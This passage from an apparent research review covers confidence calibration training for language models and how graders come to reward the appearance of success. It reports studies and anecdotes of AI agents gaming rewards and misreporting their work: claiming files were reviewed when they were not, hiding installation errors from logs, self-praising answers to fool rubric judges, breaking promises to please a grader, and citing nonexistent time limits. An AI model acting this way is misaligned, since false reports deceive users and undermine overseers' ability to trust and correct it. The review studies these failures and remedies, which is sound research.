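| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Ma and colleagues emphasise that ECE fell from 0.435 before reinforcement learning to 0.128 with DCPO. RLCR achieved nearly all of that improvement too. DCPO's clearer advantage is accuracy, which is about the same as the 60.4% that ordinary RLVR reached when the model wasn't asked for its confidence. The last row supports separating the rewards.

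DCPO's confidence reward can itself encourage overconfidence because it uses the absolute distance from the target, not the squared distance, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right. The targets are 80% for right attempts and 30% for wrong ones. Stating 60% gives an average distance of 0.24, while stating 80% gives 0.20. With squared distance, stating 60% would be best.

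### Reading confidence from two tokens

In September 2026 Fan and colleagues proposed CREDO, which calculates a model's confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model to write a number. They add two special tokens to the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low. When the model reaches the place for its confidence, software divides the probability of the high-confidence token by the sum of the two tokens' probabilities. If the high-confidence token has a probability of 3% and the low-confidence token 1%, the confidence is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 75%.

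This has two advantages over a written number. The confidence can take any value, whereas models tend to write the same few numbers. It also changes smoothly with the model's weights, so developers can calculate exactly how to adjust them. With a written number, they can only have the model try different numbers and compare the rewards. CREDO uses the same targets as DCPO but squares the distances and gives more weight to responses whose outcome differed most from the model's confidence, such as confident mistakes.

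Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on mathematics and code, three times with each method.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Code: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 58.1% | 0.182 | 0.753 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 55.3% | 0.075 | 0.815 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 57.6% | 0.153 | 0.776 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 0.933 | 60.0% | 0.064 | 0.850 |

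CREDO has a clear lead in mathematics, but its ECE on code is too close to RLCR's to show which is better. DCPO kept its accuracy in this test but was no better calibrated than ordinary RLVR in mathematics. Fan and colleagues used different training settings and test problems from Ma and colleagues, so the ranking of these methods seems to depend on such choices. There is stronger evidence that rewarding calibration helps, because four teams found a benefit with RLCR.

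The higher AUROC helps someone decide which answers to check. Of the half of its math answers that CREDO was most confident in, 98.6% were right, compared with 92.7% for ordinary RLVR. For code, the figures were 88.5% and 79.7%.

A simpler approach was almost as well calibrated as CREDO in mathematics. Fan and colleagues trained a model with ordinary RLVR and added a small separate component that learned to predict whether each answer was right. In a single run, this approach had an ECE of 0.106, compared with 0.094 for CREDO, but was less accurate (70.2% compared with 75.3%). On code, its ECE was 0.125, more than twice CREDO's 0.052 in the same comparison.

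### Learning to state low confidence first

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model states. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%. They prove that, in a simplified setting, training adjusts each confidence level at most in proportion to how often the model states it. A model that almost never says 30% therefore learns very slowly to say it, even where 30% would be right.

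RLCR seems limited in what it can do. Training Qwen3-8B with it reduced expected calibration error (ECE) but didn't raise AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematical problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT, a method by Wang and Luo's team that also dates from September 2026, adds a stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and replace the stated confidence in each with a target like DCPO's. Because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1, they select equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the examples but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't imitate mistakes. They report that this stage improved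 calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods, across 16 sets of mathematical and general questions, and kept accuracy comparable.

### Confidence in the reasoning

RL-ARC, which Lee and Lee published in October 2026, trains a model to state one confidence in its reasoning and another in its answer. It adds a penalty to RLCR's reward. The penalty grows with the difference between the two confidences when the answer is right, and with the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This is meant to prevent the model from stating high confidence in an answer but low confidence in the reasoning that led to it.

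Lee and Lee trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematical problems. On similar problems, Qwen3-8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.15 with RL-ARC, barely better than the 0.16 with RLCR, and its accuracy was nearly the same. The gain was larger for the Llama model, where accuracy rose from 52.1% to 56.7% and ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

The extra penalty also pushes stated confidence below the true chance of success. If each part of the penalty had the same weight as RLCR's calibration term, a model with a 60% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating about 48% confidence in its answer. This may help an overconfident model, but RL-ARC's lower ECE then comes partly from a general reduction in confidence, rather than from better separation of right answers from wrong ones.

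### Unfamiliar questions

Several of these studies also tested models on kinds of question that were absent from the calibration training.

| Study and method | Trained on | Tested on | ECE on familiar questions | ECE on unfamiliar questions | Ordinary RLVR, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, RLCR | HotpotQA | Six other sets | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, RLCR | Mathematics | Five other sets | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
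| Fan and colleagues, CREDO | Mathematics | Code | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Fan and colleagues, CREDO | Code | Mathematics | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Lee and Lee, RL-ARC, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Six other sets | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Lee and Lee, RL-ARC, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Six other sets | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

In every row, calibration training cut the error on unfamiliar questions by about half or more, so the models learned something more general than the success rate on one set of problems. The remaining errors are considerable, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. They add that their model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

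In the last row of the table, AUROC on unfamiliar questions was only 0.54, so the model's confidence was almost no help in finding the wrong answers, despite the low ECE.

Some questions have several reasonable answers, and one percentage can't describe them all. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR so that Qwen3-8B gives several answers, each with its own confidence. In one example about a patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, the model listed tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. Its sets of three diagnoses contained more correct ones than repeated answers from ordinary RLCR, but its first diagnosis was right less often (43% compared with 55%). On short programming tasks, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 27% to 48%.

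### From short answers to long tasks

The models above with published figures have at most 14 billion parameters, and their tasks are short questions or programs that software can check. Fan and colleagues, for example, allowed about 8,000 tokens for a mathematical answer. Kaddour and colleagues found that much stronger models had large gaps between predicted and actual success on coding tasks that take many steps. Results on short questions don't show how much the same training would narrow those gaps.

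Applying these methods to long tasks would take a lot of compute, because they learn from repeated attempts at each question. DCPO and CREDO use eight attempts per question, Damani and colleagues used 32, and CalibSFT samples 50 before reinforcement learning starts. An agent task can run for hours, so repeating it 50 times would take far more compute than repeating a mathematical problem.

The rewards also cover only the stated chance that the final result is right, not the other claims in an agent's work report.

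Training compares a model's stated confidence with the grader's verdict, which can be wrong. Damani and colleagues found that mistakes by the program that checked mathematical answers could make training unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. A model trained with tests that let incomplete patches pass, like some in SWE-bench Pro, would learn to be confident in such patches.

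## How graders come to reward the appearance of success

A program can check a mathematical answer against a known result, but the grader of a long agent task often has little more than the finished files and the agent's own report. The wording of that report therefore affects the score. Training makes high-scoring reports more common, including false ones.

### A costly task and a cheap claim

Suppose an agent has to review 100 files. Reading them all takes many steps, while writing "I reviewed all 100 files" takes a few tokens. The grader relies mainly on the agent's report, and the work looks worse if the agent admits skipping half the files than if it claims to have covered them all. The table uses invented numbers to show how these conditions combine. The amount subtracted for doing the work represents anything in training that makes long runs less rewarding, such as a length penalty.

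| What the agent does (invented example) | Score for the report | Cost of the work | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and says so | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Reads half and admits it | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Reads half and claims to have read them all | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The false claim gets the highest score, so training makes it more common. This can happen without the model planning to deceive, because GRPO and similar methods reinforce high-scoring responses regardless of why the model wrote them.

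Now suppose the grader catches a false claim with probability c and gives it a score of 0. The false claim then earns 10(1 − c) − 2 on average, so finishing the work earns more once c is above 20%. But if the agent can't finish, hiding the gap earns more than admitting it until c reaches 50%. A grader that catches a third of false claims would therefore encourage honest work on tasks the agent can finish and false reports on tasks it can't. Raising the score for an honest admission from 5 to 8 would lower the 50% threshold to 20%, but stopping halfway would then earn as much as finishing.

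OpenAI likewise blames o3's false claims on a reward for looking successful. OpenAI knows how it trained o3, but outsiders can't repeat the training to test this explanation.

### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses RLHF mathematically for cases in which the human rater can't see everything the agent did. In one example, an agent installs software and the rater reads a log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. The rater then has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

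Hiding an error can raise an agent's rating, as an example with invented values shows. Suppose the rater gives 0 to an installation the agent never attempted, −4 to a failure with a visible error and −6 to a failure with a hidden one. If the rater thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability p, they rate the empty log at −6p. Hiding the error therefore looks better than showing it whenever p is below two thirds, although it is 2 points worse. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for getting a higher rating by making the rater overestimate the agent's work.

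A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call overjustification. The agent does worse work to avoid being underrated. In another example, a successful installation produces no message by default. If the rater doubts that silence means success, the agent learns to produce long logs that the rater would rather not read.

They prove that at least one of these problems must occur if no behaviour both is best and looks best to the rater. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a rater whose choices follow their estimate of the agent's work, with some randomness. It doesn't establish how often appearance differs from reality in practice.

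One remedy is to interpret the rater's choices in light of what the rater could see. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version with this correction found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the rater's choices did not contain enough information to identify the right goal. The correction also requires knowing exactly what the rater believes, which is unrealistic for a large task.

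### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

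For the questions, they trained with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' responses. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the human evaluators, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

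| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained, spending slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

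The trained models were better at making wrong outputs look right. When arguing for a wrong answer, they kept to one line of reasoning and invented more plausible evidence, while the earlier model sometimes contradicted itself. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests, which the programs often passed.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Both sets of models went through reinforcement learning, so the flawed reward seems to have caused most of the problem. The programming result also matters for RLVR, because the training reward came from tests rather than people. Training with tests that check too little can apparently lead a model to produce wrong answers that look right.

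The evaluators were experienced readers and programming students working under time limits, so experts with more time might have caught more errors. The models are also old and small, and they wrote single answers, not reports on long tasks.

### When the grader is a language model

When no program can check a model's work, developers often have another language model grade it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *OPD Before RL* to train models to answer science questions. The judge model used a rubric, a list of criteria worth different numbers of points, and decided which criteria each answer met.

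In one example, the task was a derivation in statistical physics. One model's answer described a derivation, stated that it was at least 7,000 words long and factual, and ended, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks, but gave only 0.648 out of 1 to another model's answer that supplied actual formulas.

A keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers for remarks of this kind after 600 steps of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers and give no credit for mere claims of correctness. The model's average score over all its answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the flagged answers lost an average of about 0.57. The judge could detect missing content, but did not reliably check for it in the first grading.

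Training can also look more beneficial when the evaluator resembles the training grader. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a rubric-trained model with the untrained version, using both the rubric and criteria from physicians. With a judge from the same family as the training grader, the trained model scored 17.7 points higher on the rubric and 8.2 points lower on the physicians' criteria. With a judge from another family, it scored only 5.5 points higher on the rubric and 28.1 points lower on the physicians' criteria.

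False assurances can even enter the evidence that a grader is supposed to check. Yang and colleagues' Qwen-AgentWorld project includes a model trained to predict what a tool would return. This model learned to add assurances of success to its predicted tool results, or to repeat the judge's criteria in them. The judge gave these predictions higher scores, though they were no more accurate. An agent trained with such a simulator could receive a false success message and repeat it in good faith, and checking its report against the transcript would not reveal the error.

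Language-model judges don't accept every confident statement. Yang and colleagues also cite tests in which fixed persuasive responses with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model. But those responses weren't revised after they failed, as they would be in reinforcement learning, which tries many wordings and keeps the ones that work.

### Testing what a model believes its grader wants

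A model could learn to overclaim without any notion of a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect its honesty (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They used versions of o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training.

They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

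| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The two groups' preferences had to conflict to show which group a model was trying to please. In preliminary tests with models trained to please a known group, documents about only one group changed behaviour by roughly the same amount whichever group they described, because the models inferred that the others would want the same thing. When the preferences conflict, a model that follows the grader over its own developers is harder to explain as one trying to do what the developers want.

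The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion barely changed its behaviour. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep its promise in most runs.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar but less uniform trend in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents were about trivial preferences, such as a preference for single or double quotation marks. o3 increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference during training. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

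This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it predicts its grader will reward. It is only indirect evidence about how models report on their own work, because the experiments measured broken promises and coding style. The o3 versions also lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release.

### Greenblatt's account of apparent-success-seeking

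In an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt writes that current models try to appear to have done well on many kinds of task, sometimes at the expense of other goals. He calls this apparent-success-seeking and attributes it mainly to poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. He thinks most of the behaviour comes from a mix of habits that worked in training, and he sees no coherent plan or intentional sabotage.

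One of his examples is a request to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. Claude Opus 4.5 added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the task was done, although the script had printed errors showing it had failed.

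According to Greenblatt, agents are most likely to skip parts of a task that are difficult and whose absence is hard to notice, and they almost never volunteer that they may have done a poor job. He required an agent to work through a checklist and confirm that it had done so before it could stop, but its confirmation was sometimes false. When a reviewer pointed out missing work, the agent sometimes cited time limits that didn't exist.

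Claude Opus 4.6 left fewer tasks badly unfinished, which he credits mostly to its larger context window, but it cheated more. His work had changed at about the same time, so he doesn't treat this as a clean comparison. He also warns that he uses these models for unusually demanding work, and he expects fewer problems in closely supervised software work. Some people have told him that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, oversells its work less.

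Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using these models, and about a 45% chance that it will almost disappear. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for these, so better results on a fixed set of tasks wouldn't show whether the forecasts were right. He is less confident about overselling than about agents stopping early. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on work that no program can check and that experts often disagree about.

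### Gaming, habit or lack of ability

Models may also overclaim for reasons other than gaming a flawed reward. If the training tasks are easy and almost every run ends in success, a model can learn to finish with "everything is complete" because this is nearly always true. It may continue to do so on harder tasks, even if no grader ever rewarded a false report. An agent may also lose track of what it has done.

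Lack of ability probably explains some false reports. In Wang, Wang and Wu's study of customer-service agents, most of the wrong progress tags from the least accurate systems understated progress, a mistake that a model trying to look good would be unlikely to make. But lack of ability doesn't adequately explain overclaims on feasible tasks. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, stronger models that skipped files were about as likely to mislead as weaker ones that did. Greenblatt's observation that agents tend to skip parts whose absence is hard to notice also suggests that the omissions aren't random, though he did not measure this tendency.

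The science-question experiment suggests that habit and reward can together lead a model to praise its own answers. Wang and colleagues trained two models against the same flawed judge, but prepared them differently. The model that learned to praise itself had first imitated complete answers from a stronger model that had been given the rubric and told to maximise its score. The other model had written its own answers while the stronger model guided its choice of each token, and after the same 600 steps only 1.7% of its answers were flagged. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge reinforced claims the first model had learned by imitation.

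In a separate run without the instruction to maximise the score, the model still learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content. The first stage of training may have influenced which shortcut the model took, but the judge still rewarded it.

To separate the explanations more clearly, researchers could train copies of one agent on the same long tasks, with graders that differ only in whether they check the transcript. If the reward causes overclaiming, the copy whose grader reads only the report should overclaim more. Wen and colleagues' comparison of flawed and accurate rewards is similar, but it covered only short outputs.

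Højmark and colleagues' method could test whether agents misreport their work because of what they believe graders check. One copy of an agent would learn that graders read transcripts, and another that they read only final reports. The two copies' reports should differ if the agent is gaming the grader, but should be similar if the cause is a fixed habit or poor memory. The direction of the errors could also help identify poor memory, because an agent that merely loses track should sometimes claim less work than it did.

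### Whether the model knows

Greenblatt reports that when he asks an agent whether it completed the full instructions, it typically answers at once that it did not. The agent that had set up the machines also reported, when asked, that the script had failed. The information was available to the agents in these cases, which counts against a simple lack of ability as the explanation.

The model may not have had the gap in mind when it wrote the report, since a direct question may prompt it to look at its transcript again. Greenblatt leaves this open and gives little weight to the agent's explanations of its own motives. When an agent said it had been looking for an excuse to stop, he considered this hardly more informative than another model's reading of the transcript.

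A question can also suggest its own answer. Greenblatt once asked an AI to look for issues, and it repeatedly asked him where the issue was, although there was none. A fair test would be to ask the same question of agents that had finished their tasks. If they also denied finishing, the other agents' admissions would not be evidence that their work was unfinished.

Studies of models' internal activity have given mixed results. Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity. It detected flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them, but did little better than chance on wrong programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF-trained model. That model may not have represented its wrong programs as deceptive, or the probe may have measured the wrong signal. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a newer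 model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without knowing that a particular report is false.

An agent's transcript shows whether it opened a file, but often doesn't show whether its patch works. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents were only slightly better than chance at judging whether their finished patches worked, so asking agents directly would probably reveal skipped work more reliably than faulty work.

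### Changing what earns the reward

The most direct remedy is a grader that compares the report with the transcript. In the invented example, an agent that can't finish scores better by admitting it only if the grader catches more than half of false claims. FaithDetector, Yang and colleagues' automatic checker, would easily pass that threshold, and the same model prompted with a one-sentence request would narrowly pass it. But FaithDetector raised some false alarms, so training with it would sometimes penalise an honest report.

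A grader's accuracy could also fall during training, as agents learned which false claims it missed. Greenblatt noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project less well when its agents had already used reviews to guide their work. His combination of prompts and reviewers solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one, and it relied on his judgment of what was going wrong.

A simpler safeguard is to make the grader quote evidence for each point. For their final comparison, Wang and colleagues used a different judge that had to quote the part of the answer that met each content criterion, and they checked that the quotations were real. A grader of work reports could likewise be required to quote the tool result that supports each claim. Wang and colleagues used their judge only to evaluate finished models, so their results don't show how reliable it would be as a training reward.

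Scoring individual steps would let training penalise a false closing sentence without also penalising the useful work before it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model that received token-by-token guidance, a very detailed form of feedback, made few empty claims. But that model was never trained to imitate complete answers, and its later reinforcement learning still used one score per answer, so the experiment doesn't show that detailed feedback was the reason it made so few.

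In December 2025 OpenAI proposed "confessions", in which a model gives a separate account of where its answer fell short. The confession earns its own reward for honesty and doesn't affect the answer's score. If an honest confession added 3 points in the invented example, the agent that finished would get 9, the one that admitted the gap would get 6, and the one that made a false claim and then confessed would get 11. The false report would still earn the most, but the user would have an honest account alongside it. In Greenblatt's experience, agents usually admit unfinished work when asked, which suggests that models could learn to confess. But the confession's grader must be able to detect omissions, or a confession that hides the gap will earn the same reward as an honest one.

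## How training and test tasks differ from real work

A model could still be overconfident at work even if its grader caught every false report in training, because it would have learned how often it succeeds on the grader's tasks. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 of 100 training tasks, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. If a company then gives the same model 100 of its own tasks and it succeeds on 35 while still stating 80% confidence, it is overconfident by 45 percentage points.

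An example with invented numbers shows how its success rate could fall this far. Of the company's 100 requests, 20 are impossible. Another 30 are vague, and the model correctly guesses what the user wants in half of those. That leaves 65 possible requests that it understands correctly. It succeeds on 52 of these, the same 80% rate as in training. If a third of those 52 results have a fault that training never checked for, about 35 good results remain.

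A model could stay calibrated if it recognised the harder requests and lowered its confidence on them. The coding studies described earlier suggest that models do this only weakly.

Familiarity with the test can have a similar effect. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science test on which GPT-4 got 65% of published physics questions right but 26% of newly generated ones. Fodor attributes the difference to GPT-4 having seen published questions in training, though the new questions may also have been harder. If GPT-4 had stated 65% confidence on every question, it would have been 39 points overconfident on the new ones.

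### The main differences

| | Typical training or test task | Real work | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Someone has already solved it | May be impossible, or need access the agent lacks | The agent rarely learns that a task can't be done |
| Instructions | Complete from the start | Often vague or incomplete | The agent may do the wrong task well |
| Stability | The request stays the same | The user refines or changes it | Work that met the first request may no longer count |
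| Length | One session, with a clear end | May continue for days and build on earlier work | Small errors have more chances to accumulate |
| Scoring | A program gives a verdict at once | People judge the result by standards they may not have written down | Passing the tests looks like finishing the job |
| Late failures | Nothing after the verdict counts | Faults may appear months later | The agent never learns about them |

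Developers publish little about the tasks they train on, so the evidence for the second column comes mostly from public benchmarks. Every task in SWE-bench Verified, for example, has at least one known solution, which the project had already accepted. Fodor points out that agents in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks, could submit preliminary solutions, see their scores and try again, which a user's project rarely allows.

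Length alone can produce the fall from 80% to 35%. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes 80% of tasks with 11 steps and 35% of tasks with 52. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so their success rate should fall more slowly. The difference in length is shrinking. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) notes that newer benchmarks have agents work alone for hours or days, though on tasks with complete instructions.

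According to *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), such instructions are rarely available in practice. In its tests, agents had to solve software problems through conversation with a user, and the best coding models were not always the best at this. Tang and colleagues likewise describe developers who refine their requests turn by turn and often change direction after seeing the agent's work.

Benchmarks based on real sessions leave out some of the messiest work. *SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from conversations between developers and agents. It kept only sessions with a recoverable version of the project, a clear goal and a concrete outcome, because nobody could score the others reliably. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) adds changing requirements to 231 existing tasks, but acknowledges that it inherits the selection effects of the benchmarks it draws on. An agent could therefore be well calibrated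 on either benchmark and still be overconfident on requests too unclear to include.

### Vague and changing requests

To isolate the effect of vague instructions, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) used 69 families of tasks about running and deploying software, based on real incidents. It varied how clearly the request described the action, how clearly the request identified the system to act on, and how much damage a mistake could do, while keeping the environment and the safe action the same.

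Across five setups of widely used coding agents, agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the intended target was unclear. Signs that a mistake could do more damage had little effect on their behaviour. The agents could have asked for clarification or declined to act, so acting on a guess suggests that they treated it as good enough. This is evidence of overconfidence in their behaviour, though they didn't state probabilities that researchers could compare with the results.

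In *Asuka-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents incomplete requests for 50 web projects. After each round, a language model playing the user described what was wrong with the result. The strongest of eight models completed 52% of the projects after three rounds. The projects had about 16 criteria on average, so they might have been difficult even with complete instructions.

Agents don't necessarily succeed less often when they get a task in pieces. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, had agents attempt 700 tasks from SWE-bench Pro in several steps. This roughly doubled the cost but had no stable effect on the success rate. The information missing from a vague request may therefore matter more than the number of turns. Long conversations also aren't the norm everywhere, since only a third of the paper's 4,782 sessions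 from working engineers contained three or more user messages.

### Passing tests and passing review

A project's maintainers, who decide which proposed changes (pull requests, or PRs) to accept, look for more than a passing test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares maintainers' judgments with automatic scores on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

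The models made 475 attempts at 95 tasks, and 265 (56%) passed the tests. Maintainers would have merged about 21% of the attempts, which is 34.9 percentage points lower. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. Dividing the models' merge rates by 68% to allow for the human patches they rejected narrows the gap to 24.2 points.

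If a model predicted exactly how often its patches would pass the tests, its average forecast would be 56%. That would be 35 points too high as a forecast of how often maintainers would merge the patches, or about 24 points too high after the correction. METR didn't ask the models for forecasts, so these figures show how overconfident a model would be if it treated passing the tests as success.

The maintainers rejected some patches because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A rejection over style contradicts an agent's claim that its patch is ready to merge, but not a claim that it has fixed the bug.

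Models can pass more tests without producing many more patches that maintainers would accept. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its merge rate was barely higher. Most of the additional passes were patches that fell short only on quality. METR found some sign that test scores were rising faster than merge rates across all five models, but the trend wasn't statistically significant among models that had been the best of their time.

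A smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), looked more closely at what tests miss. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and considered none ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average.

All four of those patches lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. These faults were about as common in patches that had failed the tests, so passing was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work. The sample is very small, and both projects have unusually high standards. But the result fits METR's suggestion that models trained on rewards computed by programs may become better at the parts of a job that programs can score than at the rest.

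### What developers keep

Reviewing old benchmark tasks is still artificial. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) examined what developers do with agents' code in their own projects. The researchers measured how much of the code developers keep by replaying an agent's edits in order and checking which of its lines were in the commit, the version the developer saved.

In the first edition, from April 2026, 44.3% of agents' code survived into commits, and the pushback rate was 41% of turns, which is the figure Tang and colleagues cite. In the September edition, which has more than three times as many sessions, survival was 59.4% and pushback was 45.7%. The agents may have improved, but the data also changed. The number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

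Developers may discard working code because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so low survival doesn't show that the agent was wrong about its code. Developers chose not to commit 29.8% of all the lines that agents wrote, which was the largest loss. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions for code reused in another form and found no trace of 92 in the commit. That largely rules out hidden reuse, but doesn't show whether the deleted code worked.

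The survival rate may also be too high, because the data leave out sessions whose results the developer abandoned entirely. When agents wrote nearly all the committed code, 65.0% of their lines survived, compared with 55.9% when developers also wrote part of it. The agents may have written better code in the first group, or the developers may have checked it less carefully.

The pushback rate doesn't measure how often the agent makes mistakes either, because pushback includes corrections that supply information missing from the original request, as well as reports of broken features and outright rejections. Users objected to or interrupted the agent at 50.2% of prompts in Claude Code sessions. Yet a language model that rated each session's success gave 87.5% of sessions at least 50 points out of 100, and human raters gave similar scores to a sample of 100 sessions.

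Whether an agent looks overconfident can therefore depend on how success is defined. An agent that stated 80% confidence would seem too cautious if success meant that a session was rated 50 or higher, but too confident if it meant that a line of code survived. Missing sessions add uncertainty. The average rating was 73.2, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would be 58.6 if missing sessions made up 20% of the total and had all been abandoned and deserved a score of zero.

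Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. This rate is closer to a measure of confidence, because an agent that doubts its interpretation can ask before acting. But the right number of questions depends on how many requests were unclear, which nobody measured. Low survival also doesn't show that agents oversold their work. Baumann and colleagues cite a Transluce analysis that found overselling in 1.8% of these sessions. That is far below the share of reports with unfaithful claims found earlier, probably because overselling is a narrower category.

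Users would miss some faults, and the session rating would not reflect them. Baumann and colleagues checked each project before and after a commit with Semgrep, a program that looks for security problems in code. It flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.12 in commits written by people. A flag isn't proof of an exploitable flaw, and the agents and people may have worked on different kinds of software. But a user could accept code with a vulnerability and consider the task finished long before anyone discovered it.

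### More code and fewer extra releases

Even code that developers keep may take a long time to reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Adopting all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work independently) raised the number of commits by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases, which are packaged versions of the software, by 30%.

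The increases also shrink when the first two kinds of tool are considered separately.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

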